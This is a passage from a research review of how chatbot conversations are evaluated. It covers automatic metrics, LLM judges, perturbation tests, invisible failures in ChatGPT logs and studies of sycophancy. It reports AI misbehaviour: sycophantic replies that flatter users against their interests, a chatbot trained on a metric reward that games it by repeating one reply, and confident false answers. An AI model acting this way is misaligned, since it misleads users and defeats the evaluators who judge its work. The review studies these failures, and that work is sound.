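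They define the rate slightly differently from Guo and colleagues, dividing the number of incoherent responses by the "total number of utterances". If that total includes users' messages, 30 incoherent responses in a conversation with 120 messages from each side give a rate of 12.5% instead of 25%. The ranking of the bots would barely change, but comparing the percentages across papers would be misleading.

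In this analysis, user ratings had a correlation of −0.88 with response error rate, 0.81 with median conversation duration and 0.73 with topic depth. Guo and colleagues, who used a single month of data, reported different correlations. In both papers, the hand-annotated error rate, the only measure that counts failures, had the strongest correlation of any measure not itself made up of ratings. The size of a bot's topical vocabulary barely correlated with its ratings (0.07), and the correlations for the range of subjects (0.24) and how often topics recurred (0.37) were too uncertain to rule out chance.

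Venkatesh and colleagues needed a single score to pick the best bots. One of the schemes they tried gives a bot a point for each measure on which it is statistically level with the two bots that users rated highest. In their worked example, which has ten measures, the leading bots get 10 points and the weakest gets 2. The combined score correlated at 0.66 with user ratings. Venkatesh and colleagues present this as strong support for using the score in place of ratings, but error rate and topic depth each correlated more strongly on their own, and two of the ten measures in the example were themselves user ratings. The scheme also discards most of the information about how far apart two bots are, because it reduces each measure to a yes or a no.

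A bot's average rating is also much easier to predict than the rating of a single conversation. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a model on about 60,000 conversations to predict each one's rating from features such as the words used, the number of turns and the bot's response time. The best version's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the actual ratings. They attribute part of the difficulty to users applying their own standards. One user might give five stars to a funny bot that another would mark down for its lack of knowledge.

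## Why can a conversation score well and still fail?

A conversation can score well and still fail for at least five reasons. An average can hide one terrible reply among many good ones. Some metrics were trained on data where the bad replies were obviously bad. Qualities such as fluency no longer vary much between systems. Many metrics receive only a small part of the conversation. LLM judges can reward length or style over substance.

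### One conversation, scored and labelled

In an invented conversation, a user is planning three days in Edinburgh with her father, who uses a wheelchair. The table describes each exchange and shows the score out of 5 that a rater might give the reply for its language and relevance to her latest message.

| Exchange | What happens | Mark | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a plan and mentions the wheelchair. The assistant lists museums and leaves the second afternoon free. | 5 | None |
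| 2 | She asks for an idea for that afternoon. The assistant recommends climbing the steps of the Scott Monument. | 5 | Ignores the wheelchair |
| 3 | She points out that her father can't climb stairs. The assistant apologises and suggests the botanic garden. | 5 | None |
| 4 | She asks for the full schedule. The assistant puts the garden on the third morning. | 4 | Contradicts exchange 3 |
| 5 | She corrects the schedule. The assistant fixes it and promises to mention step-free access in every later suggestion. | 5 | None |
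| 6 | She asks where to have dinner. The assistant describes a cellar restaurant and doesn't mention access. | 5 | Ignores the wheelchair and breaks the promise |
| 7 | She points out that a cellar has stairs. The assistant apologises and names a restaurant with a step-free entrance. | 5 | None |
| 8 | She says that three hotel nights at £90 will cost £240. The assistant praises her careful budgeting. | 5 | Accepts a wrong sum (it is £270) |

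The average mark is 39/8, or 4.88. All eight exchanges are about travel, so they form a single sub-conversation, and the topic depth is 8/1 = 8. Yet half of the assistant's replies contain a failure, and one of those contains two.

The mistakes improved the topic depth score. Exchanges 3, 5 and 7 happened only because the user had to correct something. Without the mistakes, the conversation would have needed five exchanges, for a depth of 5.

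### Averaging

A conversation's mean score can hide a serious failure. If 29 replies score 5 and one scores 1, the mean is 4.87. A conversation with 26 replies that score 5 and four that score 4 has the same mean. The second conversation contains nothing worse than a few dull replies, but the first might contain dangerous advice.

Soda-Eval shows the same effect in 10,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. Mendonça and colleagues had GPT-4 list the issues in 122,648 replies from these dialogues and rate each reply from 1 to 5. GPT-4 found at least one issue in about 25% of the replies but gave about 81% of them a 5, and the mean rating works out to roughly 4.6. At least 6% of the replies therefore received a 5 despite having a listed issue.

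Some of those issues were minor. A frequent one was a lack of engagement, such as answering only "sure". Human annotators checked a sample and accepted 86% of GPT-4's decisions about issues, so some of its decisions were wrong. Even so, few readers would guess from a mean score of 4.6 that GPT-4 had found an issue in a quarter of the replies.

This cause is the easiest to fix. If developers also published the share of replies rated 1 or 2, readers could see the difference between the two 30-reply conversations. That wouldn't help with the Edinburgh conversation, where every reply got at least a 4.

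### Training on obvious mistakes

The classifiers in USR and similar metrics were trained to reject random lines, so they can do well just by checking whether a reply shares the conversation's subject and vocabulary. A contradiction usually shares both. For example, if a witness has described seeing a man come into a bank with a gun and later says "I did not see a man come in with a gun", the second statement contradicts the first but stays on topic and uses many of the same words.

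*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) tests this explanation fairly directly. Several trained metrics were very good at separating relevant replies from random ones. Every metric became less accurate when the random replies were replaced with irrelevant ones that people had written to mislead such metrics.

Other researchers have run perturbation tests, damaging a good reply on purpose to check whether its score falls. Khalid and Lee (2022), in *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, wrote programs that alter replies in 12 ways, and tried 100 examples of each on every dataset. For most kinds of damage, they counted an error when a metric did not score the damaged version clearly lower than the original.

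They tested DialogRPT, which was trained on Reddit votes and replies and has a component that separates human replies from random ones. They also tested two metrics from another group. The context coherence metric uses the language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely a reply is given the conversation so far. The logical consistency metric was trained on pairs of sentences with labels that include contradiction. The ranges below cover three collections of conversations.

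| Damage | DialogRPT errors | Context coherence errors | Logical consistency errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or misplaced reply | 13–40% | 46–50% | 45–54% |
| Contradiction | 72–87% | 26–51% | 29–33% |
| Repeating the other speaker's last answer | 89–98% | 0–4% | 59–74% |
| Dull reply | 47–53% | 78–90% | 67–81% |

DialogRPT did best on random or misplaced replies, and its lowest error rate there (13%) was on Reddit conversations, the kind it was trained on. It was far worse at contradictions. The logical consistency metric, whose training data included contradictions, missed only about a third of them. This pattern fits the training explanation well, although the metrics also differ in other ways. The programs sometimes failed to produce the intended damage, but they had worked in 84% of 250 manually checked examples, so there were too few failures to explain an error rate of 72% or more.

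A classifier that relies on shared vocabulary should also give high scores to a reply that copies the conversation. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) tested this on USR in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*. On DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, USR's classifier gave copied text an average of 0.998 out of 1 and the human replies 0.928. USR's combined score was also higher for copied text (9.43) than for the human replies (7.90).

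But random replies in training can't be the whole explanation. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, produced about 20 damaged replies for each of 160 conversations. Some repeated the previous message, either alone or before the genuine reply. On DailyDialog, the trained metric UniEval failed to rank the genuine reply above these repetitions in 76% of cases. LLM judges had no special training on random replies, yet GPT-3.5 failed in 39–48% of cases, depending on how the researchers extracted the score. GPT-4o failed in only 5–6%, so using a stronger model seems to largely solve this particular problem.

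### Training towards the middle

*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) introduced ADEM, a neural network trained on human ratings from 1 to 5. It scores a reply by comparing it with both the conversation and a reference reply. Its scores matched human ratings much more closely than BLEU scores did.

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested ADEM on Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. ADEM's average score was 2.75. It stayed at 2.75 when the researchers reversed the word order and fell to 2.73 when they jumbled the words. Using the conversation itself as the reply raised the average to 3.03. Answering every message with "fantastic! how are you?" scored 3.18, the highest result in this set of tests.

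Part of the explanation is that ADEM's developers trained it with a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the predicted and human ratings. If the human rating is 5, a guess of 3 gets a penalty of 4 and a guess of 1 gets a penalty of 16. A model that can't tell good replies from bad ones does best by staying near the average, and the developers suggested in their 2017 paper that this is the likely cause of ADEM's cautious scores.

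Sai and colleagues add a reason that comes from the formula. ADEM represents the conversation, the reference and the reply as vectors *c*, *r* and *y*, and computes

score = (*c*ᵀ*My* + *r*ᵀ*Ny* − *α*) / *β*,

where *M* and *N* are tables of learned numbers, and the constants *α* and *β* bring the result into the range from 1 to 5. For a given conversation and reference, this simplifies to *a*ᵀ*y* − *b*, a linear function of the reply. If two replies score 2.6 and 2.9, any reply whose vector lies halfway between theirs must score 2.75, however good or bad it is. ADEM's reply vectors also lay close together, so nearly all its scores did too.

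Khalid and Lee found a more extreme case in a metric that predicts user satisfaction in task-oriented dialogue. Most of the ratings in its training data were the same, and it gave nearly the same score to every conversation, damaged or not. Its error rate on contradictions was 96–98%.

### Saturation

Rating a quality can only separate systems if some of them lack it. For *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, three experts read 100 dialogues from SODA, the GPT-3.5 collection that Soda-Eval also uses, and found no fluency problems. The researchers couldn't calculate how well the experts' fluency ratings correlated, because the ratings didn't vary.

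In Soda-Eval, Mendonça and colleagues compared their reading of 100 SODA dialogues with an earlier study of chatbots built before 2022. The figures are the share of replies with each issue.

| Issue | Chatbots before 2022 | GPT-3.5 dialogues in SODA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 48% | 0% |
| Common sense | 28% | 12% |
| Coherence | 15% | 14% |
| Repetition | 7% | 8% |
| Fluency | 1% | 0% |
| None | 47% | 71% |

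Relevance problems disappeared in the GPT-3.5 dialogues, but coherence problems stayed almost as common as they were with the older chatbots. Fluency already did little to distinguish the older chatbots from one another. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the older chatbots, because they talked with real people, while GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of each SODA dialogue. Mehri and colleagues predicted this kind of shift at their 2021 workshop and expected evaluators to move on to long-term coherence and common sense.

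*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now score above 9 out of 10 on MT-Bench. But in the paper's own test of long dialogues, the best model satisfied every requirement in only 41.1% of its replies.

Coherence is harder for judges to score than fluency, which complicates the obvious remedy of scoring coherence instead. The experts who read the 100 SODA dialogues found 12 incoherent. GPT-4, given the same guidelines, called six incoherent, and only two of those were among the experts' 12. In one that it missed, a speaker plans to move back to her home country, tells her partner that they won't be in different countries, then invites him to visit her there. The experts gave this dialogue an overall score of 2, and GPT-4 gave it a 5.

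This also casts doubt on correlations that researchers obtained with older chatbots. The judging method LLM-Eval had a reported correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of whole conversations in the FED dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, its correlation with the experts' overall ratings of the SODA dialogues was 0.38. One hundred dialogues is a small sample, and other differences between the datasets may explain part of the drop.

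Judges have improved since then, but not equally on every quality. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, had eight chatbots talk with simulated users in six languages. Annotators with professional expertise then labelled 600 of the dialogues for eight kinds of issue. The researchers gave the same task to a range of judges, including GPT-5, and calculated an F1 score for each issue:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

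F1 combines precision, the share of a judge's flags that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it flags. A judge that flags 40% of the dialogues that lack empathy, and is right in 40% of its flags, has an F1 of 0.4. Even the best judges scored below 0.4 at detecting a lack of empathy or common sense. They came close to the annotators on repetition, false facts and unintelligible text, and they recognised dialogues without issues about as well as people did.

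The true gap may be wider. Mendonça and colleagues chose many of the 600 dialogues because GPT-4.1 had flagged something in them, so the sample probably underrepresents issues that language models tend to miss. But empathy is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

### Scope

In the sixth exchange of the Edinburgh conversation, the user asks for a restaurant and the assistant describes one. A metric that receives only this exchange must give it the same score whether or not the assistant promised at any earlier point to mention step-free access. Improving how the metric scores the exchange can't change that, because the promise isn't in its input.

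Khalid and Lee's results give some idea of how much the context contributes. They tested the context coherence metric alongside a fluency metric that also uses GPT-2 but receives only the reply. When they repeated words unnaturally in a reply, the coherence metric made errors in 1–5% of cases and the fluency metric in 80–99%. They attribute the gap to a mismatch between the fluency metric's training on full conversations and its use on isolated replies. Missing information can't explain the gap, because repeated words are visible without any context.

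An evaluator needs to see the whole conversation to find a broken promise, but seeing it isn't enough. GPT-4 missed 10 of the 12 incoherent SODA dialogues even though it was given each one in full and those dialogues averaged only about four turns.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer perturbation test that generates pairs of conversations about the same document. One conversation has no clear flaw, and the other has a single flaw in one exchange, such as contradicting an earlier claim or violating an instruction given at the start. The flawed reply must match the others in tone and length so that style doesn't give it away. A second model checks that the flaw is present and that nothing else is wrong.

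To get credit, a judge has to pick the better conversation and name both the flawed exchange and the type of flaw. A judge that guesses picks the better of two conversations half the time, but if it also had to guess among, say, six exchanges and seven types of flaw, it would be fully correct only 1 time in 84. Tang and colleagues found very large differences in ability among 21 judges. The weaker judges tended to give the same type of flaw repeatedly, and rewriting the prompt for a mid-ranked judge did not bring it up to the level of the best judges at its cost.

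### Length, confidence and style

An LLM judge can receive the whole conversation and still base its score on the wrong features, such as length. In their 2023 paper on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

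Later tests use the same idea. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds repeated sentences to answers in several languages, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) makes answers longer or shorter while keeping their quality the same. In both tests, a judge that scores the longer version higher is rewarding length.

Automatic evaluators can also miss small formatting errors. Vasselli and colleagues put a label such as "user:" or "teacher:" in front of genuine replies, which made them slightly worse. On DailyDialog, when GPT-4o gave whole-number scores, it failed to rank the clean version higher in 27% of cases, many of them ties. With G-Eval's probability weighting, the figure dropped to 3%. The whole-number scores still correlated slightly better with human ratings, so a researcher who chose between the two methods by correlation alone would have picked the one that failed this test more often.

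At minimum, a judge's verdict should depend on whether the reply meets the stated criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a separate work from the similarly titled MT-Bench paper, tested this with pairs of replies to the same conversation, one written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave the right verdict on both replies in 37.7% of 493 pairs. It gave both replies the same verdict in 44.4% and got both wrong in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each reply would give the right verdict on both in 25% of pairs. Larger judges would presumably do better, but many researchers use small ones to save money.

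The evidence about confidence is less direct, because none of these experiments varied confidence while keeping everything else the same. But a judge that cannot check a claim has little to go on except how it sounds, so a confident made-up answer may well score higher than an honest "I don't know".

Judges also sometimes score a dialogue too low. In one SODA dialogue, a speaker wants to patent a catalytic converter he has invented. GPT-4 marked the dialogue down because catalytic converters already exist, an objection the human experts hadn't considered.

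### When a cheap average is good enough

Automatic scores are still useful. Topic depth tracked user ratings of the Alexa Prize bots about as closely as the hand-annotated error rate did. Mehri and colleagues point out that automatic metrics are consistent, whereas people often rate the same utterance differently. They add that human evaluation is too expensive to repeat for every small change during development. For Soda-Eval, having GPT-4 assess a reply cost about one cent, compared with an estimated 30 cents for a person to do it.

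Averaging a small sample of ratings works well for weak systems because their mistakes are frequent and easy to see. Suppose that a fault lowers a reply's score by three points, and that good replies get a 4 or a 5 depending on the rater's taste. One pair of chatbots has faults in 30% and 15% of replies, and a pair of stronger assistants has faults in 1% and 0.5%. The table shows roughly how many replies a developer would need from each system for the difference in average score to reach two standard errors.

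| Systems | Comparing average ratings | Counting faulty replies |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in 30% and 15% of replies | 70 | 60 |
| Faults in 1% and 0.5% of replies | 11,000 | 2,400 |

The average rating is nearly as efficient as the fault count for the weak chatbots, but it requires almost five times as many replies for the strong assistants because harmless variation between 4s and 5s obscures their rare faults. The calculation also assumes that raters notice every fault, which becomes less realistic as the faults get subtler.

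An average score also becomes unreliable once developers train a system to raise it. Deriu and colleagues used each of six metrics separately as the reward for training the chatbot Blenderbot. In many cases, the chatbot learned to give the same reply to everything. On DailyDialog, one of these replies was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" MAUDE, the metric used as the reward in that case, gave the reply an average score of 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.898 for replies written by people.

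## Do users notice the failures that metrics miss?

Users notice some of the failures that metrics miss, but they often don't show it, and they tend to rate agreeable replies highly even when the agreement misleads them. Developers who rely on complaints and ratings will therefore miss many failures. The evidence comes from recorded conversations, which researchers search for corrections and complaints, and from experiments that ask people what they thought of a chatbot.

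### Complaints about an early chatbot

See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, studied Chirpy Cardinal, an Alexa Prize socialbot. An annotator read 100 randomly chosen replies from the part of the bot that used a language model and found errors in 53 of them, such as ignoring the user or referring to something the user hadn't said. Users immediately expressed dissatisfaction after only 8 of those 53 replies (15%), whether by complaining, asking for clarification or saying they wanted to stop. Some users patiently taught the bot instead, for example by explaining what cleaning a room involves.

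Users also complained when the bot had made no error. Objections about privacy had no clear relation to the bot's errors, because people disagree about what is private. Some users were suspicious of questions as ordinary as what they were doing that day.

See and Manning then trained a model on about 315,000 examples to predict whether a reply would lead to dissatisfaction in the user's next message. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.30 with dissatisfaction, but on the 100 annotated replies they were almost uncorrelated with bot errors (0.02). The model had mostly learned to recognise users who were already unhappy.

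Predicted dissatisfaction was still useful for choosing between replies. For each of 270 conversations, the chatbot generated 20 possible replies, and an evaluator compared a random one to the one with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction. The evaluator preferred the reply with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction in 46.3% of cases and the random one in 35.6%. This is probably because all 20 replies follow the same conversation, so the user's existing mood can't affect how they are ranked. Dissatisfaction can therefore help a developer improve a chatbot, even though it is a poor measure of how many errors the chatbot makes.

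### Invisible failures in ChatGPT conversations

The largest study of this question is *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). Potts and Sudhof sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their anonymised transcripts. The sampled conversations took place from April 2023 to May 2024, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof left out immediate refusals and conversations that WildChat had marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable.

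Language models annotated the conversations in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately read each transcript and tagged its turns with signals. Fifty of the signals concern the AI, such as a factual error or false confidence, and 13 concern the user, such as correcting the AI or expressing frustration. Then Opus 4.6 received a short report of these signals, without the transcript, and decided whether the conversation had failed and how. The report also showed which signals all three models had agreed on.

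A failure is visible if the user reacts to it, for instance by correcting the AI or repeating the request, and invisible if the user gives no overt sign of a problem. A mixed conversation contains both kinds. The Edinburgh conversation would be mixed, because the user objected to the stairs but not to the wrong hotel sum.

Opus 4.6 tagged 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations as failures. Of these, 49,368 (79%) were invisible, 7,632 (12%) were visible and 5,557 (9%) were mixed. A monitoring system based on overt signs would flag at most 21% of the failed conversations, which is the visible and mixed ones combined. Potts and Sudhof conclude that it would catch just 12%, but that figure leaves out the mixed conversations, which also contain a visible failure.

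Potts and Sudhof sort the failures in invisible and mixed conversations into eight types, and one conversation can have several.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The AI states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it. |
| Silent mismatch | The AI gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant, and nobody remarks on it. |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to the user's original goal. |
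| Death spiral | The AI keeps giving much the same reply despite the user's corrections. |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI contradicts an earlier statement without acknowledging the change. |
| Walkaway | The user stops writing before reaching the goal, without complaining. |
| Partial recovery | The AI or the user spots a problem and corrects course, but the result is still incomplete. |
| Mystery failure | The user doesn't get what they wanted, and no other type explains why. |

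The walkaway was the most common type, but the silent mismatch and the confidence trap also each occurred more often than visible failures. Only 10 conversations were mystery failures. Among the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures, probably because programmers can easily check whether code works.

### How far to trust the 79%

The figure depends heavily on very short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message. These users never replied to the assistant, so any failure in their conversations is invisible almost by definition. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%.

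Users who leave without replying may also be satisfied. Someone who gets a good recipe and someone who gets a useless one may both just close the window. To label the second case a walkaway, the annotating model has to infer that the last reply didn't meet the user's need, and nothing the user did can confirm that inference.

The annotating models found the walkaway hard to judge from the conversations themselves. On a sample of 10,000, Potts and Sudhof compared the labels from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 when both read the transcript and when both read the signal report:

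| What the two models labelled | Kappa from transcripts | Kappa from signal reports |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the conversation failed, and how visibly | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Whether it was a walkaway | 0.16 | 0.81 |

Potts and Sudhof chose the signal reports because they gave the higher agreement. But a shared report can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Each report already combined both models' opinions, and the models then drew their conclusions from that same report. Much of the disagreement had moved to the first stage, where kappa was only 0.49 for factual errors and 0.55 for whether the AI had missed the user's intent.

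Human labels would be a better test, but none cover the full sample. Potts and Sudhof each reviewed 100 transcripts while developing the types, and argue that checking even one transcript thoroughly can take extensive research. Both work at Bigspin AI, a company active in this area, so they have a commercial interest in the finding that ordinary monitoring misses most failures. They have published their code and data, so others can check the labels.

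The study gives good evidence that many failures draw no complaint from users. The exact share is much less certain. For conversations in which the user had a chance to respond, 50% is a fairer estimate than 79%.

### The same prompts with newer models

To find out whether the results still apply, Potts and Sudhof had two Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and two GPT models (5.4 and 4.1) answer the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate per conversation fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, and the walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap were still the most common types.

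The drop in failures is large enough that much of it is probably real. But Opus 4.6 was now labelling its own replies and those of similarly capable models, so it may have missed errors that it would also make. The 2,000 prompts also seem unrepresentative. If 41.7% of single-message conversations in the large sample had failed, about 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail to produce the overall rate of 62.6%, which is hard to believe.

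The persistence of invisible failures is much weaker evidence. No user responded to the new replies, so no reaction could have made a failure visible.

The annotating models tagged 27.9% of Sonnet's replies as delivering more than the user had asked for, compared with 17.2% of the originals. They still tagged 21.7% of Sonnet's replies for going ahead without asking a needed question, down from 39.5% of the originals.

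### Skilled and unskilled users

In a follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined whether users who are better at working with AI notice more failures. "Fluency" here means the user's skill, not the wording of replies. They sampled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the user's skill in each as minimal, low, moderate or high. They labelled failures with the same two-stage method as before.

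| | Minimal skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of these with only visible failures | 12% | 59% |
| Share of these with only invisible failures | 86% | 22% |
| Conversations with at least one invisible failure | 21% | 26% |

The first three rows are the study's results. The last row follows from them, since 24% × 0.88 is 21% and 64% × 0.41 is 26%. Skilled users reacted to a much larger share of the failures, but they still didn't react to at least one in about a quarter of their conversations.

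Potts and Sudhof attribute skilled users' higher failure rate to harder tasks. These tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled users' tasks. In a regression that controlled for task complexity, subject and conversation length, more skilled users were more likely to succeed, and their failures were more likely to be visible.

Part of this result is circular. Sonnet 4.5 rated users' skill from the same conversations, counting repeated refinement of a request as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of a lack of it. A user who pushes back is therefore likely both to be rated more skilled and to make a failure visible. The study doesn't establish that teaching people to push back would help them find more errors, although that seems plausible.

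In the follow-up, Potts and Sudhof also found that users had pasted variants of one viral prompt for the image generator Midjourney into 4,335 of the conversations. The replies often didn't match what the users had specified, and Potts and Sudhof removed these conversations from most of the follow-up's analyses. The earlier sample of 100,000 covers part of the same period and almost certainly contains many of them, so this one prompt may have noticeably affected its failure rate.

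### Users who are dissatisfied but don't show it

A user can notice a failure and say nothing about it. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came directly after such a reply. The researchers tested whether a program could pick out these messages.

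They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly a program's precision averaged over strict and lenient settings. Random guessing would score 17.8%, the best method scored 33.2%, and GPT-5.1 scored at most 26.1%. Some methods improved a lot when they could compare the message with the user's previous one. For example, one user had asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and replied to the result with just "SHORTER".

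The dataset is small, and a better detector might find more failures. Still, the low scores suggest that users noticed some failures in WildChat that an outside reader could not see.

### Do users prefer sycophantic replies?

A rating button could in principle capture dissatisfaction that users don't put into words. But it works badly for sycophancy (agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of truth or their own interests), because the user giving the rating is the one being flattered.

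In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight exchanges.

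Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher. In the live chats, those with the sycophantic version also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. They were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants described sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as objective or fair about equally often, which suggests that many didn't recognise the sycophantic chatbots' bias.

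The main weakness is that the live chats compared the sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered.

In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, and a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. They then chose one to continue with, without knowing which was which. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective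 advice. All three had the same instructions on tone, so a friendlier style is unlikely to explain the result.

Making a chatbot even more agreeable may not raise its ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the default model. They first tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user argued for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

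Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. Their average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the objective version and 4.41 with the default. The two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the default in satisfaction, respect or trust, perhaps because the default was already quite sycophantic.

Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so users may have rated the objective version lower because it sounded cold. They also measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer. Still, the results suggest that a developer who chose among these versions by user satisfaction would reject the most accurate one. Training on such ratings carries a similar risk. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 and partly blamed a reward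 based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

### Can users recognise sycophancy?

People can miss sycophancy even when it makes them worse at a task. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with little machine learning experience to fix two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. One supported the students' misconceptions, and the other corrected them. With the sycophantic chatbot, students kept more of their misconceptions, relied more on unhelpful advice and did significantly worse. Yet they rated the chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% reported no difference between them. The sample was small, and beginners are less able than experts to recognise bad advice.

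Some users notice sycophancy without prompting. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes online discussions in which users complained that ChatGPT's praise had become meaningless because the chatbot would validate any position. About 1.29% of the discussions raised this kind of trust problem. Other users welcomed the validation.

Users are much more likely to notice a failure when asked about it directly. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. But recognising sycophancy did not always reduce trust. Participants trusted chatbots less when they found them obsequious, while their ratings of uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust.

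## What taxonomies of dialogue failure exist, and how were they made?

Researchers have built failure taxonomies in two main ways. Some start from a theory of how conversation should work and list the ways a reply can depart from it. Others collect replies that went wrong and sort them into groups. The most detailed taxonomy for chatbots, by Ryuichiro Higashinaka and colleagues, combines both methods. Taxonomies for language models mostly come from studying failed conversations, and each covers a narrower area, such as emotional conversations or tasks that involve software tools.

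### Starting from theory

The usual theory comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that speakers cooperate and expect each other's remarks to serve the purpose of the conversation. He divided this expectation into four groups of maxims: quantity (giving as much information as the other person needs and no more), quality (saying what is true), relation (being relevant), and manner (being clear).

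In the 1990s, researchers used the maxims to classify the errors of a flight reservation system. *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, 2015) applied them to small talk. For the study, 116 people, mostly dialogue researchers and their collaborators, held 1,146 text conversations in Japanese with a chatbot from the phone company NTT DOCOMO. Annotators then rated how hard it was to continue the conversation after each of the bot's messages, and marked about 42% of the messages as breakdowns or possible breakdowns.

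To sort these cases, Higashinaka and colleagues first asked how much a reader must see to recognise the error. An utterance-level error is visible in the message alone, and a response-level error in the message together with the one before it. A context-level error requires more of the conversation, and an environment-level error requires knowledge from outside it. They then applied Grice's maxims at two of these four levels:

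| Maxim | Response level | Context level |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Excess/lack of information | Excess/lack of proposition |
| Quality | Non-understanding | Contradiction |
| Relation | No relevance | Non-relevant topic |
| Manner | Unclear intention | Unclear relation |

That gives eight of the 16 types. The other eight came from reading the bot's messages and the annotators' comments. Three are utterance-level errors, such as bad grammar, and three are environment-level errors, such as a lack of common sense. The last two are misunderstanding a word and missing a change of topic. Higashinaka's group later called the taxonomy "theory-driven", although half of its types came more from observation than from Grice.

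Annotators found the types hard to apply. Three people each labeled 580 faulty messages with one type per message, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for any number of annotators, averaged 0.24. It rose only to 0.40 for agreement on the level alone. They most often confused the response and context levels, even though the instructions recommended hiding the earlier conversation while checking for response-level errors.

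Grice's maxims may be part of the problem. When a user asked about the bot's hobby, it asked when the user's last trip was. This is labelled "no relevance" in the taxonomy, but an annotator could just as well say that the bot's intention was unclear or that it hadn't understood the question. Grice was describing people who mostly make sense, so a listener can usually work out why they said something strange. Early chatbots' strange remarks often had no purpose that a listener could work out.

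### Starting from data

For their other taxonomy, also from 2015, Higashinaka's group asked dialogue researchers to describe chatbots' errors in their own words, and had a program sort more than 1,500 of these comments into groups. The program used a statistical method called the Chinese restaurant process, which doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. Each comment either joins an existing group or starts a new one. Before the program considers the wording, the probabilities for the next comment after *n* others are

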